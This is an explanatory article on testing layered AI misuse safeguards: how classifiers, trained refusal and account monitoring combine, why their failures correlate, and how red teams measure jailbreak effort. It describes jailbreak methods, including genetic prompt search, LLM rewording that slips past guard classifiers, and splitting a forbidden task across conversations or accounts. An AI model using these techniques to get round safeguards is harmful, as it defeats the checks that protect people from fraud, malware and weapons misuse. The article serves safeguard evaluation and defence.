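# End-to-end testing of AI safeguards, from jailbreak attempt to real-world harm

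## What an end-to-end test of AI safeguards is

Companies that sell access to large language models, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), forbid uses including fraud, malware and help with biological weapons. A safeguard, or layer, is one measure meant to stop such misuse, such as training the model to decline or having a second program scan its answers. An end-to-end test follows an attempt at misuse through all the safeguards, from the first prompt to an effect, whether on people, in a laboratory or on a computer network. Most tests examine only one safeguard or stop once the model has given a forbidden answer.

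The attacks are mostly jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a universal jailbreak more strictly, as a recipe that turns any question into one the model answers as if it had no safeguards.

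A red team is a group of people or programs that attacks a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. How hard the team should try depends on the threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what they want, and what skill, money and access they have. Clymer and colleagues assume a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. If a red team playing that novice fails, that is very little evidence that a state intelligence service would also fail.

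The safeguards are separate from the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Measuring what a model can do is therefore different from measuring what a stranger can get out of the product.

### The safeguards, in the order a request meets them

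Some companies check users' identities before accepting any requests. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper does this at sign-up, mainly to make it harder for banned users to return under a new name.

The request then goes to an input classifier, a separate AI model that sorts text into permitted and forbidden. In the simplest design, the classifier rejects a harmful request at once and logs the incident. Companies also use milder responses. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that steer the answer by adding instructions to the prompt, and that stop the model from responding entirely only in a narrow set of cases. If a classifier flags a biology question to Claude Fable 5, the question may be sent to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update cut these switches by about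 85% in the company's own testing, mostly benefiting people with everyday health and educational questions.

False refusals, which are harmless requests that the system blocks or declines, are a drawback of any classifier, and a stricter threshold produces more of them. Anthropic openly accepts this for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers. It sets a "safety margin" in which the system blocks some harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through.

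The next safeguard is the model's own trained refusal. Developers train models on human feedback to decline harmful requests. They also use adversarial training, in which they construct jailbreaks and teach the model to resist them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers need specific examples of failure to train against, so attackers with a new method tend to be ahead of them.

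If the model answers, an output classifier checks the answer before the user sees it. In Clymer and colleagues' design, this classifier reviews the request and answer together, which helps when the request is disguised but the answer is plainly harmful. Some classifiers use the model's internal activations instead of its text. OpenAI added these for its GPT-5.6 model, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

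Account monitoring is slower and often acts after the answer has gone out. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for each account, because some misuse looks harmful only in aggregate. It can then warn the user or terminate the account. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts that it rates as higher risk. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer suspends a suspicious account, then warns the user, then bans the account, and a human reviewer reports the worst cases to the authorities. These measures limit how many more tries the attacker gets and may bring in the police before any harm occurs, but they can't take back an answer the attacker already has.

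The remaining defences are outside the company's control. For a scam email, they include the spam filter, the recipient's own suspicion, the bank and the police. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) report that an 85-year-old retired physician told them he had nearly lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the transaction. They also note that filters that match emails against known malicious patterns are much less effective when a model can write every email differently.

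The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, sorts the company's own measures differently in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. System safeguards stop a user from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, access safeguards keep the attacker out altogether, and maintenance safeguards keep the others effective over time. Patching is an example of maintenance. The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe retrains both the model and its classifiers every 24 hours on newly found jailbreaks, so test results for a system like that soon go out of date.

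### From attempt to harm

For an attempt at misuse to end in harm, four things have to happen. The attacker gets past the safeguards (bypass, $B$). The answer is useful for the purpose (usefulness, $U$). Someone acts on it (action, $A$). And the act succeeds against the defences outside the company (success, $S$). The probability of harm from one attempt is the product of the four, each conditional on the ones before it:

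$$P(\text{harm}) = P(B)\times P(U\mid B)\times P(A\mid B,U)\times P(S\mid B,U,A)$$

As an invented example, if one attempt in five gets past the safeguards, half of the resulting answers are useful, the attacker acts on half of those, and one act in fifty succeeds, then the probability of harm per attempt is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02, or one in a thousand. Removing the safeguards would raise it to one in two hundred, if nothing else changed. An attack success rate is the share of attempts (or, in some studies, of forbidden requests) on which an attack obtains a harmful answer. It covers only the start of this calculation, so whether a 20% rate is alarming depends on the other three numbers.

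The conditions after the vertical bars matter. $P(U\mid B)$ is the share of useful answers *among those that got past the safeguards*. Suppose an output classifier catches the most detailed answers and lets vague ones through. Grading answers from an unprotected model will then overstate how useful a successful jailbreak is. Separate measurements can also understate success at the later steps, because an attacker skilled enough to beat every layer may be better than average at those steps too. Multiplying a bypass rate from one study by a success rate from another, with a different model and different attackers, can therefore give a result that is too high or too low. This seems to be the best argument for running the whole chain in a single test.

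Attackers also try more than once. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of fifty attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92%. Banning the attacker after the tenth attempt lowers that chance to about 40%, provided they cannot open another account. So a safeguard can matter even if it hardly affects the success of a single prompt, and a test that leaves it out will not measure that effect.

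The product also covers only one attempt, while society cares about the total harm from all attempts. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, model total risk from the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. They argue that risk assessment should go beyond a model's capabilities because real-world harm is what matters.

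### Harm compared with what

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with the model than with the other means available, such as web search, and it is the quantity needed to decide on safeguards. If a model's email fools five people in a hundred and a swindler's own fools four, the model's uplift is one extra deception per hundred people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with the model and their results are compared with a baseline such as the internet without AI. Clymer and colleagues apply the same approach to risk as a whole, subtracting the risk if the developer had never deployed the assistant from the estimated risk with the safeguarded assistant on the market.

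Choosing the baseline is difficult because comparing single emails leaves out volume. Heiding and Lermen argue that volume is much of the problem, because a model can produce thousands of distinct messages at negligible cost and in languages the attacker does not speak.

The baseline also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw at that time would have helped an attacker greatly, assuming no other tool could find it. The same behaviour today would give an attacker no additional help, because every scanner detects the flaw.

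The baseline should also include other companies' models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, found that the cost of breaking leading models varied by more than a hundredfold, and they warn that an attacker who fails against one model can switch to another. Strong safeguards on one model may therefore prevent less harm than their test results suggest. But including other models in the baseline also gives every developer an excuse, because each can conclude that its own model adds little harm even if the models together add a lot. Comparing with a world that has no such models avoids this problem, though it doesn't describe the choice that any single company faces.

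### Four kinds of test

Tests of safeguards differ mainly in where along this chain they start and stop.

| Test | Starts with | Stops at | Links it can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component test | Prompts or answers fed to one safeguard | That safeguard's decision | Part of bypass |
| Whole-system test | An attacker facing all the safeguards as deployed | What the attacker obtains | Bypass, and usefulness if someone grades for it |
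| Outcome test | A jailbroken answer already in hand | An effect on people, in a laboratory or on a network | Usefulness and success |
| End-to-end test | An attacker facing all the safeguards as deployed | The same kind of effect | Bypass, usefulness and success |

A component test of an input classifier might use a thousand requests for emails that pose as messages from a bank and a thousand harmless requests for newsletters. With the rest of the system switched off or absent, a researcher runs the requests through the classifier and counts how many of each kind it flags. These counts give the classifier's detection rate and its rate of false refusals.

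In a whole-system test, a member of a red team opens an ordinary account and tries to get the AI to write the email while every safeguard is active, including account bans. The tester records whether they got a usable email and how many hours, how much money and how many accounts the attempt took.

An outcome test starts where that one stops. The researcher sends the jailbroken model's emails to study volunteers and counts how many click on the link. This count shows whether the emails work, but not how much the model added. To measure that uplift, the researcher also has to send a second group of volunteers emails that a person wrote unaided.

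The end-to-end version joins the two. The researcher sends volunteers only the emails that the red team extracted from the deployed system, through a working spam filter, and can then report how many attempts at the prompt ended in a click. This still doesn't capture the full harm. An ethical experiment can't steal people's savings, so it uses the click as a proxy for the loss and leaves out any intervention by the bank or the police. The experiment also doesn't measure the action link, because the researcher always sends the emails, which fixes that probability at one. Only evidence about real criminals can provide a realistic figure.

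Component tests are by far the most common of the four. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, note that researchers normally evaluate each safeguard alone, and that attacking the assembled system tests something different. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists several earlier comparisons of attacks and defences and finds that none had systematically evaluated combinations of defences. Companies also publish component results. OpenAI says that its Astra model refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and presents this as progress in the model layer. These figures are useful for comparing the two models, but they don't measure the chance that an attacker also gets past the classifiers and the account monitoring.

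These kinds of test can overlap. Clymer and colleagues recommend a whole-system test that measures one component, account bans, separately. Bans are turned off in the main test because constant bans would interrupt the red team and make the results erratic. Instead, the developer tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty, which a separate team estimates by trying to get around the identity checks.

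Beaumont (2025) uses "end-to-end" more loosely in *Our 2025 year in review* to describe the AI Security Institute's biosecurity red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic. The results he reports are vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreak paths, so by the definitions above this red-teaming is closer to a whole-system test.

The first question in this work is whether the layers hold together when someone attacks them all at once, and whole-system tests help answer it. The second is what a breach leads to. A test that ends with the model's answer cannot show this, however thorough it is, and far fewer researchers have gone further. Heiding and Lermen, who sent emails written by jailbroken models to older volunteers, have noted that few studies go from jailbreaking a model to evaluating the harm its output could do.

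## Why results for single safeguards do not predict the whole system

Developers stack safeguards because they expect one to catch what another misses. A common analogy is a row of Swiss cheese slices, where a harmful request gets through only if the holes line up. If the safeguards' miss rates simply multiply, two layers that each miss one harmful request in ten would together miss one in a hundred, and a third layer of the same quality would bring that down to one in a thousand.

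Multiplying like this is correct only if the layers fail independently, meaning that a miss by the first doesn't make a miss by the second more likely. If the requests that fool one layer also tend to fool the other, the real figure is higher. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that researchers who study combined safeguards usually assume independence because the mechanisms look different.

### Two layers that miss the same requests

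Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of harmful requests that two layers miss, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 means that the misses are unrelated. A correlation of 1 means that the layers miss exactly the same requests. When both layers check the same request, the chance that both miss it is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

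The first term multiplies the two miss rates, and the second corrects for overlap. With two layers that each miss 10%, the square root is 0.09. If the layers are independent, they let through 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If $\rho$ is 0.5, they let through 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%. If $\rho$ is 1, they let through 10%, and the second layer adds nothing. A developer who multiplied the two rates when the correlation was 0.5 would understate the risk by a factor of 5.5.

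The correlation can be misleading if the two layers differ greatly in strength. Suppose one layer misses 3% of requests and the other misses 72%. Even if every request that gets past the strong layer also gets past the weak one, $\rho$ cannot exceed about 0.11. A low correlation therefore does not prove that a weak layer catches what a strong one misses.

### Design diversity

Engineers who build safety-critical software met this problem decades ago. Running two copies of a program protects against a broken processor, but both copies contain the same bugs. Engineers proposed design diversity as a remedy: separate teams write different versions of the program, and the system compares their outputs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews the idea and its mixed reception. Airbus used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft. Boeing decided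 against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch errors in the requirements.

If two versions of a program each failed once in a thousand demands, and their failures were independent, they would fail together once in a million. Littlewood and Strigini (2004) write in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* that claims of independence are rarely if ever correct. In experiments, versions written by separate teams failed together much more often than independence predicts.

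Eckhardt and Lee gave the standard explanation in 1985. Some inputs are harder than others, and they tend to be hard for every system. Suppose one attack in five is hard to spot, and each of two layers misses a random half of the hard attacks and none of the easy ones. Each layer then misses 10% of all attacks. The layers share no flaw, and their failures on any particular attack are unrelated, but both miss a quarter of the hard attacks, which is 5% of all attacks. Multiplying the two miss rates would give 1%.

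Littlewood and Strigini apply the same reasoning to a pair of intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for signs of an attack. Let $\theta_A(x)$ and $\theta_B(x)$ be the chances that detectors A and B miss a particular attack $x$, and let $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ be their average miss rates over all attacks. If the two failures are independent for each particular attack, then for the next, unknown attack

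$$P(\text{both miss}) = Q_AQ_B + \operatorname{cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

The covariance measures how much the attacks that are hard for A to detect are also hard for B. In the invented example it is 0.04, four times the product. Testing each detector alone gives the two averages but not the covariance, so the two detectors with the best individual scores may not make the best pair.

Security specialists objected that redundancy is useless against a deliberate attacker, because whoever defeats one defence can defeat its copy. Littlewood and Strigini reply that this depends on the attack. Guessing a separate, well-chosen password for each of thirteen servers takes about thirteen times as much work as guessing one, but if all thirteen run software with the same back door, breaking into all of them takes little more work than breaking into one.

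Failures can also be negatively correlated, at least in theory. Littlewood and Miller showed that requiring developers to use different methods can make one version fail mainly where the other succeeds. According to the summary of this result in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026), such a system can perform better than one whose parts fail independently. So in theory a second layer can be anything from useless to unusually good, and only measurement can show where a given pair falls.

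### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

The obvious measurement is to attack each safeguard separately, list the forbidden requests that get through each one, and see how far the lists overlap. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that this does not give the $\rho$ in the formula. A serious attacker writes a new prompt for each safeguard, so the two lists come from different inputs. They admit that an earlier version of their own paper described safeguards as failing on the same inputs when the inputs were different. They separate three quantities:

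- Shared vulnerability by request. Can an attacker who tailors a prompt to each safeguard get the same forbidden requests past both?
- Shared failure by prompt. If both safeguards receive one identical prompt, do both miss it? This is the quantity in the formula.
- Breach of the assembled stack. How often does an attacker succeed against all the layers running together?

None of these can be inferred from the others. Suppose a system has a filter that blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, and a classifier that judges what the text means. An attacker may be able to get the same request past each of them separately, using a fluent prompt for the filter and a disguised one for the classifier. Shared vulnerability by request is then high. But if the classifier blocks the fluent prompt and the filter blocks the disguised one, neither prompt gets past both.

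Safeguards used together can be stronger or weaker than their separate test results imply. A successful prompt has to get past all of them, and such prompts may be much rarer than those results suggest. The safeguards also run in sequence, so one that rewrites the prompt changes the input to the next.

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three by putting seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023. They chose a weakly protected model because a safeguard that never fails has no failures to correlate. They attacked it with the 100 forbidden requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set, and ran each attack three times, for 300 attempts per safeguard.

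The main attack was a genetic search, which produces successive generations of prompts and keeps those that work best. It tried a median of 720 candidates per request and took account of the safeguard it faced. Each search against a safeguard started from prompts that had already worked on the bare model, so those prompts had been through more rounds of searching than the ones used against the bare model. A useless safeguard can therefore score slightly worse than no safeguard. The table shows the share of attack attempts that succeeded, along with results for a second attack and for 100 harmless requests.

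| Safeguard | How it works | Success, genetic search | Success, second attack | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The model's own training only | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the model finds improbable | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Token-anomaly statistic | Blocks text with an odd surface form, without using a model | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Early-layer probe | Classifies the model's activations early in processing | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
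| Middle-layer probe | The same, about halfway through | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds an instruction that encourages refusal | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| Perturbation aggregator | Runs several altered copies of the prompt and takes a vote | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Guard classifier | A separate model that checks both prompt and answer | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.26 |

Against the genetic search, only the guard classifier greatly reduced attack success, from 0.74 to 0.03. The perturbation aggregator helped a little, and the other five safeguards left attack success within the margin of error of the unprotected model. The automated grader that labelled the answers made errors, but far too few to explain that drop.

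### A control with no safeguard present

For each of the fifteen pairs of safeguards that exclude the guard classifier, Alotaibi and Ahmed compared the requests that the attack got past one safeguard with those it got past the other. The correlations were between 0.49 and 0.65. On their own, these suggest that the safeguards share weaknesses.

As a control, they ran the same attack repeatedly on the unprotected model. Any two of those runs also succeeded on many of the same requests, with an average correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards exceeded that average by more than 0.026, which is less than the variation among the three estimates of the control (0.56 to 0.66). The overlap between two safeguards was therefore about as large as the overlap between two unprotected runs, so the experiment gives no reason to attribute it to the particular combination of mechanisms.

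Most of the overlap seems to come from the requests, much as Eckhardt and Lee's explanation would predict. Some forbidden requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever safeguard the model has. After Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each request succeeded against the model without safeguards, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171. The safeguards are still not independent, because their correlation, though no higher than the control, is well above zero.

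Two safeguards can miss many of the same attempts even when their correlation is low. The pairs that included the guard classifier had correlations between 0.01 and 0.11, yet the likelihood filter let through nearly everything that the guard classifier let through. The guard classifier missed about 3% of attempts and the filter missed 72%, and with miss rates that far apart, their correlation could not be much higher than 0.11.

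Alotaibi and Ahmed also pooled 800 prompts from all their searches and ran each safeguard on them. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of the prompts, so their results had a correlation of exactly 1, which looks like a perfect shared weakness. Four of the seven safeguards passed on the unprotected model's answer nearly every time, so a correlation between them mostly measures how often they do nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend running the unprotected model on the same prompts in any such comparison, because that shows which safeguards change the outcome.

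A safeguard's block rate does not show how many of the blocked prompts would have succeeded without it. In a repeat of the experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, a model of the same size that refuses much more readily, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts. But its pattern of failures still matched the unprotected model's almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.965. Most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The token-anomaly statistic blocked only 295 prompts, but many of those would have succeeded.

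### Attacking the assembled stack

For the third quantity, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the genetic search against several safeguards combined and compared the result with a prediction from the separate tests. The prediction counts a request as breached only if the attack had got it past every layer individually. This is already more careful than multiplication, because it accounts for overlap between the lists.

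| Stack attacked on Vicuna-7B | Predicted | Measured | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly statistic | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Both probes | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal-priming prompt | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Token-anomaly statistic and perturbation aggregator | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Six layers, without the guard classifier | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
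| All seven layers | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. The six-layer stack did better than its best single layer, with a rate of 0.57 compared with 0.65. Multiplying the six individual rates would have given about 0.14, so the independence assumption fails badly here. Even the prediction that allows for overlap was too optimistic, as the stack achieved less than half of the predicted improvement over the best single layer.

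Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the shortfall to layers that interact once assembled. For the pairs, luck in the search may be enough to explain it. Two runs against the bare model each succeed on 74% of requests and have a correlation of 0.62, so by the formula above, both succeed on only about 67%. For two layers that do nothing, their method would therefore predict 67% where a fresh attack achieves 74%. That gap of 7 percentage points is about the size of the gaps they found, which were 6.7 to 8.7 points. The effect would be larger with six separate searches, since each could by chance fail on a request where it could have succeeded. The attack results are therefore weaker evidence of interaction between safeguards than they first appear, but the practical warning still holds, because anyone who combines single-layer results from one run each will make this error.

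The seven-layer stack, which includes the guard classifier, let through 2.3% of attempts, and the guard classifier alone let through 3.0%. In 300 attempts that is a difference of two, far too small to tell whether the other six layers contributed anything.

The guard classifier's strength also depended on the attack. In the second attack, another language model reads the target's replies and rewrites its own prompt. This attack tried only 24 candidates per request, a thirtieth as many as the genetic search, and did much worse against the bare model and most of the safeguards. But against the guard classifier, its success rate was 0.19, compared with 0.03 for the genetic search. Trying fewer candidates can't explain a higher success rate. Alotaibi and Ahmed think the genetic search produces prompts that still look like jailbreaks to a classifier, while the second attack rewords the request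 until it looks harmless.

The refusal-priming prompt's ranking moved in the opposite direction. It was useless against the genetic search but had the lowest rate of all, 0.07, against the second attack. A developer who tested with only one attack would have kept one of these safeguards and dropped the other, and might have made the reverse choice after testing with the other attack. The low figure for the seven-layer stack comes from the genetic search, so it does not measure the stack's strength against attackers in general.

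### The price in false refusals

A stack of this kind blocks a request if any layer flags it, so its false refusals accumulate. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran 100 harmless requests, written as counterparts to the forbidden ones, through each safeguard and then the assembled stack. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60 of the requests were refused by at least one of them, while the assembled stack refused 83.

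These results are better evidence that safeguards interact, because nobody was searching for prompts that work and so luck in the search could not affect them. All three runs also gave the same figures. The stack refused 23 harmless requests that every layer had let through by itself. Two of the layers change how the model generates its answer. The refusal-priming prompt adds an instruction, and the perturbation aggregator alters the text. Together they produced refusals that neither produced alone. On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts, the seven layers would have refused 90% based on the individual tests, but the assembled stack refused 99.5% (398 prompts).

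Overlap between safeguards lowers the total number of false refusals, because a harmless request that two safeguards would both refuse counts only once. If the seven safeguards had refused harmless requests independently, the total would have been 81 instead of 60. Combining them into one system added enough false refusals to cancel this reduction.

Counting both kinds of error, the full stack seems worse than the guard classifier alone. The guard classifier alone let through 3% of the genetic search's attempts and refused 26% of the harmless requests. With six more layers, the stack let through 2% of attempts, a change too small to distinguish from chance, and refused 83% of harmless requests, too many for any company to sell it as a product. The six layers without the guard classifier let through 57% of attempts and refused 82% of harmless requests.

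Alotaibi and Ahmed set the thresholds in advance, tuning each adjustable layer to block 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions. At that setting, the middle-layer probe still blocked 26% of the harmless requests in the benchmark. Those requests were designed to resemble the forbidden ones, so the blocking rates for everyday traffic would probably be lower.

### How far the result carries

Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat are small models from 2023, and companies now deploy far more capable models with safeguards built for them. The experiment covered only single prompts, two attack methods and one order of the seven safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that changing the order would make it a different system.

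The Llama-2 results show that the method becomes less informative when protection is strong. The genetic search succeeded on about 15% of attempts against the bare model, and the three estimates of the control ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, so comparisons between it and pairs of safeguards had little meaning. The model refused half of the harmless requests with no safeguards added, and all of them with the seven-layer stack. Without the guard classifier, the stack let through 6.3% of attempts, compared with 1.3% predicted from the separate tests and 5.3% for the best single layer. This agrees with the main experiment, but it is based on a small number of successful attempts.

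With all seven layers on Llama-2, none of the 300 attempts succeeded. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that it takes about 4,600 tests without a failure to be 99% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. By the same calculation, 300 tests without a failure support only a limit of about one in 65. That limit also assumes the tests resemble what the system will face in use, and an attacker can try something else.

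*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports a comparable measurement for newer models in a related setting. Its safeguards check the actions of AI agents, which are models that can carry out tasks such as deleting files or changing a database. One layer uses 174 fixed rules to detect dangerous patterns in the text of a proposed action. The others are general-purpose models, including GPT-5.5 and several versions of Claude, each of which reads the action and judges whether to allow it. Yang tested them on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which should have been blocked.

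Two of the judges, Claude Haiku and Claude Opus, each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If they had failed independently, both would have missed the same 1.1% of actions, but the overlap was 5.2%. The formula above gives a correlation of about 0.43, not far from the invented example of two layers that each miss 10%. The rules alone missed 13.4%. Combined with Claude Opus, they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if the two failed independently.

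Using a second judge from another company did not keep the judges from missing the same cases. When Yang counted referrals to a human as misses, the misses of the OpenAI and DeepSeek judges had a correlation of 0.50, within the range for the other pairs of judges. Adding a layer that worked in a different way did help, but a layer's individual score was a poor guide to how much it would add. A set of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's misses from 13.9% to 11.1% (again counting referrals as misses), yet the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through.

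However, Yang tested the safeguards on a fixed set of actions, with nobody trying to beat them. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matches none of them. The rules and all three main collections of actions also came from the same project. On the collection covering cloud services, for which the standard rules were not written, the rule layer missed 53%. On another team's collection of risky code, every layer missed most cases, and the overlap between the rules' misses and the judges' misses was only about halfway from complete overlap to independence. Yang tested formally for independence and could not establish it.

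Alotaibi and Ahmed tested outdated models against attackers who adapt, while Yang tested recent models with no attacker. Both found that layers of a similar kind miss many of the same cases. Neither study shows whether a rule layer would stay as useful against people trying to get round it, though that seems unlikely.

### When correlated layers still help

A second layer reduces the number of successful attacks whenever it blocks something that the first would have let through. If $p_1$ is the first layer's miss rate, the reduction is

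$$p_1\times\bigl(1-P(\text{second misses}\mid\text{first misses})\bigr)$$

In the example with a correlation of 0.5, adding the second layer cuts successful attacks from 10% to 5.5%. A developer might have hoped for 1%, but the second layer still stops nearly half of the attacks that get past the first. Diverse software did better in experiments, where *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) puts the average gain at one or two orders of magnitude, even though the versions made similar mistakes. No attacker was looking for the mistakes those programs had in common, so the gain from layering safeguards against misuse will probably be smaller.

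Adding a layer helps most when developers choose it for the attacks that the existing layers tend to miss. Littlewood and Strigini call this tailored diversity, and it requires test results for each type of attack instead of one average. Suppose two types of attack are equally common, and the first layer misses 2% of one and 18% of the other, for an average of 10%. Suppose also that layers fail independently within each type. If a second layer has the same miss rates, the pair lets through about 1.6% of attacks. If the second layer's miss rates are reversed, its average is still 10%, but the pair lets through only 0.36%.

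The difference is larger when the attacker can choose the type of attack. Against the matching pair, a sensible attacker uses the type that both layers handle badly, and 3.2% of attempts get through. Against the complementary pair, 0.36% of attempts get through with either type. An average over a fixed mixture of attacks hides this, which is one reason red teams that test commercial systems look for the least protected route through the whole product.

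False refusals matter as much as the overlap. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, the likelihood filter blocked none of the fluent prompts from the genetic search. But it blocked every prompt containing a known, machine-generated attack string, and it refused no harmless request that the model would have answered without safeguards. If many attackers reuse such strings, a filter like this is worth adding, as long as nobody relies on it to stop other attacks.

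## How testers attack the deployed system as a whole

A whole-system test records both what the red team obtains and how much work that takes. The team may be the company's own staff, a nonprofit, a crowd of contestants, or a public body such as the UK AI Security Institute. The testers first have to decide what kind of attacker to imitate, how to access the model, what counts as success, and how to measure effort. Two teams that make different choices can publish very different results for the same model, and both can be correct.

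### Choices before the first prompt

Testers define the threat model first because it determines the subject of the requests and the skill of the attacker. The subject alone can change the result substantially. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that his red team at the UK AI Security Institute needed about 5 hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. He attributes the gap to companies investing in safeguards for a narrow set of requests. This narrow focus also explains why a model can look robust in its developer's documents while people post its harmful answers on social media within days.

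The time needed to develop a jailbreak also depends on the attacker's skill. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives times for expert red teamers and predicts that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack. If the threat model is about novices, expert times understate the difficulty, at least until somebody publishes the expert's jailbreak.

Testers also have to decide how to access the model. Most people use a consumer app, while programmers use an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model. An attacker on the API can automate the work and control more of what the model receives. The UK AI Security Institute warns that some kinds of access create extra weaknesses, such as interfaces that lack certain safeguards or let customers retrain the model. Testers should therefore use whatever access the imagined attacker could get and leave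 the safeguards as the company ships them.

Bans and patches are harder to handle. A team that attacks a live product from ordinary accounts may lose those accounts, and the company may fix a weakness halfway through the test. These interruptions are realistic, but they make the result depend on how quickly the company reacted, and nobody can repeat the test. Freezing the system makes the test repeatable but removes the interruptions. Clymer and colleagues' time penalty for lost accounts keeps some of the realism and some of the repeatability.

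Testers also need to define success. Counting a single shocking sentence would set a low bar. The UK AI Security Institute looks for jailbreaks that reliably extract forbidden information with about the same accuracy as a similarly capable model without safeguards. Other teams set a numerical threshold, such as success on 75% of a list of requests. An attack that works on 60% of the list then counts as a failure, even though it would still be useful to a patient attacker.

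An attacker can split a forbidden task into questions that look harmless, ask them in separate conversations and combine the answers. A safeguard that judges each conversation by itself may find nothing to block, and a grader who scores the answers separately may also miss the harm. Testers can measure whether the attack works only by scoring the finished task. Monitoring a whole account may catch some of these attacks, but not if the attacker spreads the questions over several accounts or several companies' models.

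### Why effort is more informative than pass or fail

The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it has tested, but the systems differ in how much effort it takes to break them. With only a pass/fail result, a company that had spent a year on its safeguards would look no better than one that had done nothing. Effort also matters for the threat model because an amateur with a small budget may give up long before a professional would.

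The Institute illustrates this with two leading systems released six months apart, which it attacked with requests about biological misuse. On the earlier system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a vulnerability that was already public. Breaking the later system took more than 7 hours and required a new universal jailbreak. The newer safeguards raised the time needed about fortyfold, but both attacks worked about equally well.

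Each of these times comes from a single search, so luck could explain part of the difference. Suppose testers are equally likely to succeed in every minute of work, however long they have already been looking. If two systems are equally hard to break, the chance that the second search takes at least $r$ times as long as the first is

$$P(T_2 \ge r\,T_1) = \frac{1}{1+r}$$

For 7 hours against 10 minutes, $r$ is 42 and the chance is about 2%. Luck is a poor explanation for such a large gap, although the Institute chose this pair as an example and may have picked it because the gap was large. Davies also says that some companies' latest models took his team about 30 minutes and others about 5 hours. By the same formula, a tenfold gap would occur by luck about 9% of the time, so a single pair of searches with that gap is weaker evidence that one company's safeguards are better than another's.

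Davies himself calls time a "pretty rough metric". The number of hours depends on the testers' skill, their software and the attacks they already know. It also measures only how long it takes to find a jailbreak. Once somebody publishes the jailbreak, the next attacker may need only minutes to use it, as long as the company hasn't fixed the flaw.

Such times are easy to misread when the tests cover different topics or models. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) reports a newer result, in which the Institute's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. This does not mean safeguards had weakened since the 7-hour result, because that earlier test was about biology. The 10 minutes that Davies gave for requests outside biology may be a better comparison, and would make six hours a large improvement.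 However, he was describing a different model and did not say whether those requests involved hacking.

The number of prompts in an attack can also be a poor measure of the hours it took. The newspaper's reporter watched the team break another chatbot with a program that sent thousands of prompts. Few people would type that many by hand, but using the program may have taken little of the testers' time.

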